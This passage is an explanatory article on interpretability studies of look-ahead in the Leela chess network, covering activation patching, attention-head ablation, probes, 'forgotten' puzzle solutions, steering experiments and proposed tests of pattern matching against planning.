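Jenner and colleagues wanted many puzzles that a player would probably have to look ahead to solve, like the one in which White gives up a knight on g6 to mate with a rook on h4. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them using a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of 10% or less and the full network gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which favours lines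 where the reply is nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed.

They then made a slightly different version of each board, on which the winning move no longer works. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. Jenner and colleagues kept the candidates that cut the full network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed the small network's. From these, they picked the one that changed the small network's choices least. A difference that affects only the full network is more likely to involve later moves than something obvious, such as a new attacker next to g6. In the knight puzzle, the two boards differ at h6, on the file where the rook gives mate.

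### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching shows which squares hold the information that the network needs:

1. Run the network on the changed board and record its activity at every square in every layer.
2. Run it on the original board, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how much less likely the network is to choose the winning move.
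4. Repeat for all 64 squares and 15 layers, which makes 960 tests per puzzle.

Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds. If a move has probability p, its log odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

Log odds put moves that start with different probabilities on a common scale. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0. If patching reduces its log odds by 1.88, its probability falls to 13%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to 58%.

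In the knight puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in the network's early layers, since that is the only square where the two boards differ. In the late layers, patching g6 has the largest effect, since the network reads off the knight's move there. Neither result is much evidence of look-ahead. But in the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, and h4 is where the rook will land two moves later.

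Across the whole set, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 also reduced the log odds of the right first move, by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential other square in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's landing square and the square where the boards differed. Patching that square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

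When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the other moves, that square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest this is because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

### The route back to the first move

Information about h4 can help the network choose the knight move only if that information reaches g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

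An attention head has 4,096 numbers, one for each ordered pair of the board's 64 squares, that set how much information passes from one square to the other. In L12H12, the largest is often the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Jenner and colleagues set only that number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

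Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. The researchers found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow a bishop's moves and 29 that follow a rook's. In the knight puzzle, a rook head could carry information from h4 up the file to the king. To test the role of these heads, the researchers took puzzles with longer solutions and blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads that matched the piece moving there. They kept the connection to the square the piece came from, so the network could still consider the move itself. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. These results are the study's best evidence that the network evaluates a future move by its consequences.

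Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. The probe is given the first move's landing square and compares the network's activity there with its activity at every other square. It was right in 92% of new puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. A probe on the small network would be a stricter control, because that network plays chess but rarely finds these solutions.

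### What the selection leaves open

The filters picked positions where look-ahead was likely and its traces would be easy to find. If the network had chosen a wrong move, researchers would not have known which line to look for. The filters don't use the third move's landing square, so they can't explain why that square stands out, but they do limit how far the result generalizes.

In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Most effects were much weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles, where the connection in head L12H12 that stood out elsewhere mattered less than the head's other connections combined.

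The experiments therefore show look-ahead in some positions, especially hard ones with sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The experiments also don't show how often look-ahead determines the network's move in ordinary play, where many good moves require no calculation.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to puzzles with longer solutions, including about 2,200 that are seven moves long. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of first move. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the network's limit.

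The results depended heavily on the type of line. The fifth move's square mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece the player had moved on move three. It hardly mattered when the fifth move was a recapture on the square where the opponent had just landed. Third moves followed the same rule, and L12H12 carried information back from third, fifth and seventh moves in lines of the right type. This suggests that the network reuses one method at different distances. The method is specialized, though, since L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, and a different head, L12H17, mattered more in lines that do not.

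Cruz also looked for evidence of search, using 609 puzzles selected from about 4 million. In each, the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and was confident about how both lines would continue. Suppose one line is a queen move followed by a rook move, and the other is a bishop move followed by a knight move. If the network compares the two lines, damaging its information about the later knight move should make the queen move more likely.

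Patching the third move's square in one line did tend to raise the odds of the other line's first move. The effects were small, and Cruz analysed groups of only 36 to 111 similar puzzles. These results are evidence that later moves in both lines affect the choice, but they don't show that the network runs a search that keeps branching. It could also have recognized two familiar attacks and compared them.

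### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles the network solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) covers puzzles it failed, including many where it seemed to have the solution partway through.

The logit lens is a technique for seeing which move the network favours after a given layer. It sets the later layers' contributions to zero and passes the activity straight to the part that scores moves. The readings from earlier layers were usable policies, even though the scoring part was trained on the last layer, and they got stronger with depth. In a tournament between these policies, the one read from the input was rated 351, the one from the second-to-last layer 1670, and the full network 2268.

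In one puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen by capturing on f1 with check, which forces mate on Black's next turn. The table shows the probabilities the network assigns to this move and to the top move in its final output, a queen retreat to c8. Layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
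| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The high figure after layer 0 can't come from much look-ahead. At that stage, the network also gives high ratings to three other queen captures that lose, so it is probably just favouring captures and checks. By layer 12, it rates the winning capture far above the others, but two layers later that rating has fallen almost to zero.

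Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if some earlier layer ranked the right first move highest but the output did not. They counted such a puzzle only if the full network found the player's later moves once the first had been played for it. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, so forgetting is common among hard positions. The effect also appeared in several other Leela networks.

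Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten solutions. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

### Whether look-ahead failed

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar traces of look-ahead. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. A probe could find that square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In the queen puzzle, cutting the single connection in L12H12 reduced the probability of the sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of the original 5.8% came from look-ahead.

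A trace of look-ahead doesn't prove that an earlier layer found the move by looking ahead, so Sandmann and colleagues measured the two separately. By their measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. They then took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Also cutting a similar connection in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%.

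These percentages are minimums, because information about the third move can travel by other routes. Still, in many forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer may have favoured the right move for a simpler reason, such as a bias towards moves that give check.

The network's value function gives another reason for caution. Its average estimate of the chance of winning a forgotten puzzle is 21.6% before the player moves and 75.6% after the right move. If look-ahead had fully worked out the win, one might expect the first figure to be higher. Sandmann and colleagues' explanation is that the value function predicts the result given the moves the network is likely to play, and in these puzzles it is unlikely to play the winning one.

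### Steering against safe play

To find out what overrules the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured how successive layers rank moves differently. They used Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, to score properties such as the safety of a player's king. For each layer, they averaged the change in a property's score over all legal moves, giving more weight to moves that the layer assigned a higher probability.

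Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 50 points and a retreat raises it by 20. If a layer gives the sacrifice 60% and the retreat 40%, the average change in king safety is 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 20 = −22. If a later layer gives them 10% and 90%, the average is +13. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favored attacking moves, and the late layers favored moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

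A correlation like this doesn't show that the preference for safety removes the solutions, so they weakened it and watched what happened. They calculated the direction in the network's activity that most increases its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They then moved the activity at every square the opposite way in layer 13, just before the final layer:

h′ = h − 0.5 · n · v

Here h is the vector at a square, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and n is the average length of such vectors in that layer.

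On 10,000 general puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting, and the network played the solution in 71.7% of them. Changes of similar size in random directions did not have this effect.

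The experiment shows that the network's preference for safety affects which move it plays. It is weaker evidence that the network had already found each solution that steering recovered. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The answers to puzzles are often sacrifices, so a network that sacrifices more readily will solve more puzzles whether or not it had worked them out. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their steering direction merely favours captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this accounts for only part of the gain. Ordinary games would be a useful test, because most sacrifices in them are mistakes.

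### How one network can contain both

Each layer of the network adds to what earlier layers have worked out, and the final choice depends on the total. Some parts can contribute the results of look-ahead while others contribute preferences that are usually right. For example, suppose that look-ahead gives a sacrifice a score of 2 and a preference for safe moves gives a retreat a score of 3. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of 27% and 73%, so the network retreats. If steering cuts the retreat's score to 1, the sacrifice has a 73% chance, although look-ahead contributes exactly as much as before. (The real network rescales its activity after every step, so the contributions don't add up this neatly.)

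Training would keep such a preference because it helps on average. The final layer causes the errors on the forgotten puzzles, but it adds about 600 Elo points to the network's strength. The second-to-last layer gets the first move right in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether training had taught the network to avoid these solutions. They ran the search that produces Leela's training examples on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move. Such positions probably never came up in training. The network seems to have learned a preference that suits ordinary positions and applied it to rare ones where it is wrong.

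The complete program usually corrects the mistake. The table shows how often it plays the right first move in forgotten puzzles as the search grows, using either the network's final policy or the second-to-last layer's.

| Positions searched | Final policy | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

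### Judging ability from moves

The queen's retreat to c8 doesn't show that the network is unable to find a mate three moves away, because a small change to its activity or a search of a few positions is often enough to produce the winning move. The network can represent the better move in its middle layers and still not play it. This differs from the Einstellung effect in chess experiments, where a familiar solution kept players from finding a better one.

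A move, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent looks ahead. This matters to evaluators because an ability that never showed in tests could appear once someone adds a search or retrains the network for a different purpose.

### Could a stored pattern leave the same traces?

Critics have suggested that pattern recognition could explain the traces. In an online discussion, *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, one participant argues that the network could have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the black king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. A network that recognized this pattern would not need to work out any line of play.

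A network that matched a memorized pattern would still have to check whether the rook can reach h4 and what it would attack from there, and h4 is the obvious place to store the answer. Patching that square would then damage the network's choice of move. An attention head would have to carry the answer to g6, and a probe could read the rook's destination because the pattern includes it. The main experiments of Jenner and colleagues would therefore come out much the same way. A reply in the discussion describes a continuous range between the two explanations, from a pattern tied to particular squares to a general method that works for any pieces anywhere on the board.

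Some results suggest that the network has learned a general method for looking ahead. The attention heads that follow a rook's moves work across the whole board, and the network seems to treat third, fifth and seventh moves alike. Other results suggest stored patterns, including the special treatment of sacrifices and checkmates and the weak role of the opponent's reply. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way.

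More detailed tracing has not resolved the question either. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) follows individual pieces of information through a network. In one position, the network finds a knight sacrifice on g6 that leads to mate in two turns, and information about the follow-up travels back to g6. In another, information that a knight could defend h7 against mate appears at h7, then passes to the square where the knight should go. These cases show how information about later moves reaches the current move, but a network using a stored pattern would need similar routes.

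The evidence for look-ahead is weaker in chess than in Sokoban, where researchers found the weights that extend a route and could make the agent follow a different one. Patching in chess has mostly damaged the information behind a good move. Nobody has yet written a new third move into the network and seen the network choose a first move that prepares for it.

### An experiment that could decide

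The two explanations make different predictions about combinations the network has never met. Researchers could train one copy of the network on ordinary data and another on data that lacks a certain kind of attack but still contains the attack's separate parts. They would also have to remove positions where the attack is only a threat, because the search results for those positions reveal that the attack works. Training on filtered data is practical, since Mészáros and colleagues did it with a larger chess network.

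Removing more and more related attacks would show how general the network's knowledge is.

| Removed from training | Kept in training | What success would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifices on g6 that open the h-file for mate | The mirror image, with a sacrifice on b6 and mate on the a-file | A pattern tied to particular squares |
| All knight sacrifices that open a file for mate | The same attacks with a sacrificed bishop or rook | A pattern tied to the knight |
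| All sacrifices that open a file for mate | Sacrifices for other purposes, and mates on files that were already open | A stored pattern for the whole attack |

Both copies would then face the same puzzles from the missing category, so differences in puzzle difficulty could not affect the comparison. If the network builds a line from the moves of individual pieces, the copy trained on filtered data should solve nearly as many puzzles as the other, and patching should show the usual effect at the third move's square. If the network relies on stored attacks, the filtered copy should fail and patching should not show that effect.

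The forgotten puzzles show why counting solved puzzles can miss look-ahead. A network that had seen fewer successful sacrifices would probably play more safely, so it might find the attack and then reject it. Researchers should therefore also check which move the network prefers after each layer, and test the network with its preference for safety reduced. If the solution appears in the middle layers and depends on the third move's square, the network has looked ahead even if it plays another move.

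A second test would edit the line itself, as in Sokoban. Researchers could build positions with two promising sacrifices, one that prepares a rook move to h4 and one that prepares a queen move to a different square. They would strengthen the network's activity for the queen move on the square where the queen lands, without changing the activity on the squares of either sacrifice. A network that works backwards from later moves should switch to the sacrifice that prepares the queen move. A stored pattern for the queen attack might produce the same switch, so this test would be most informative with the network that had never seen that attack in training.
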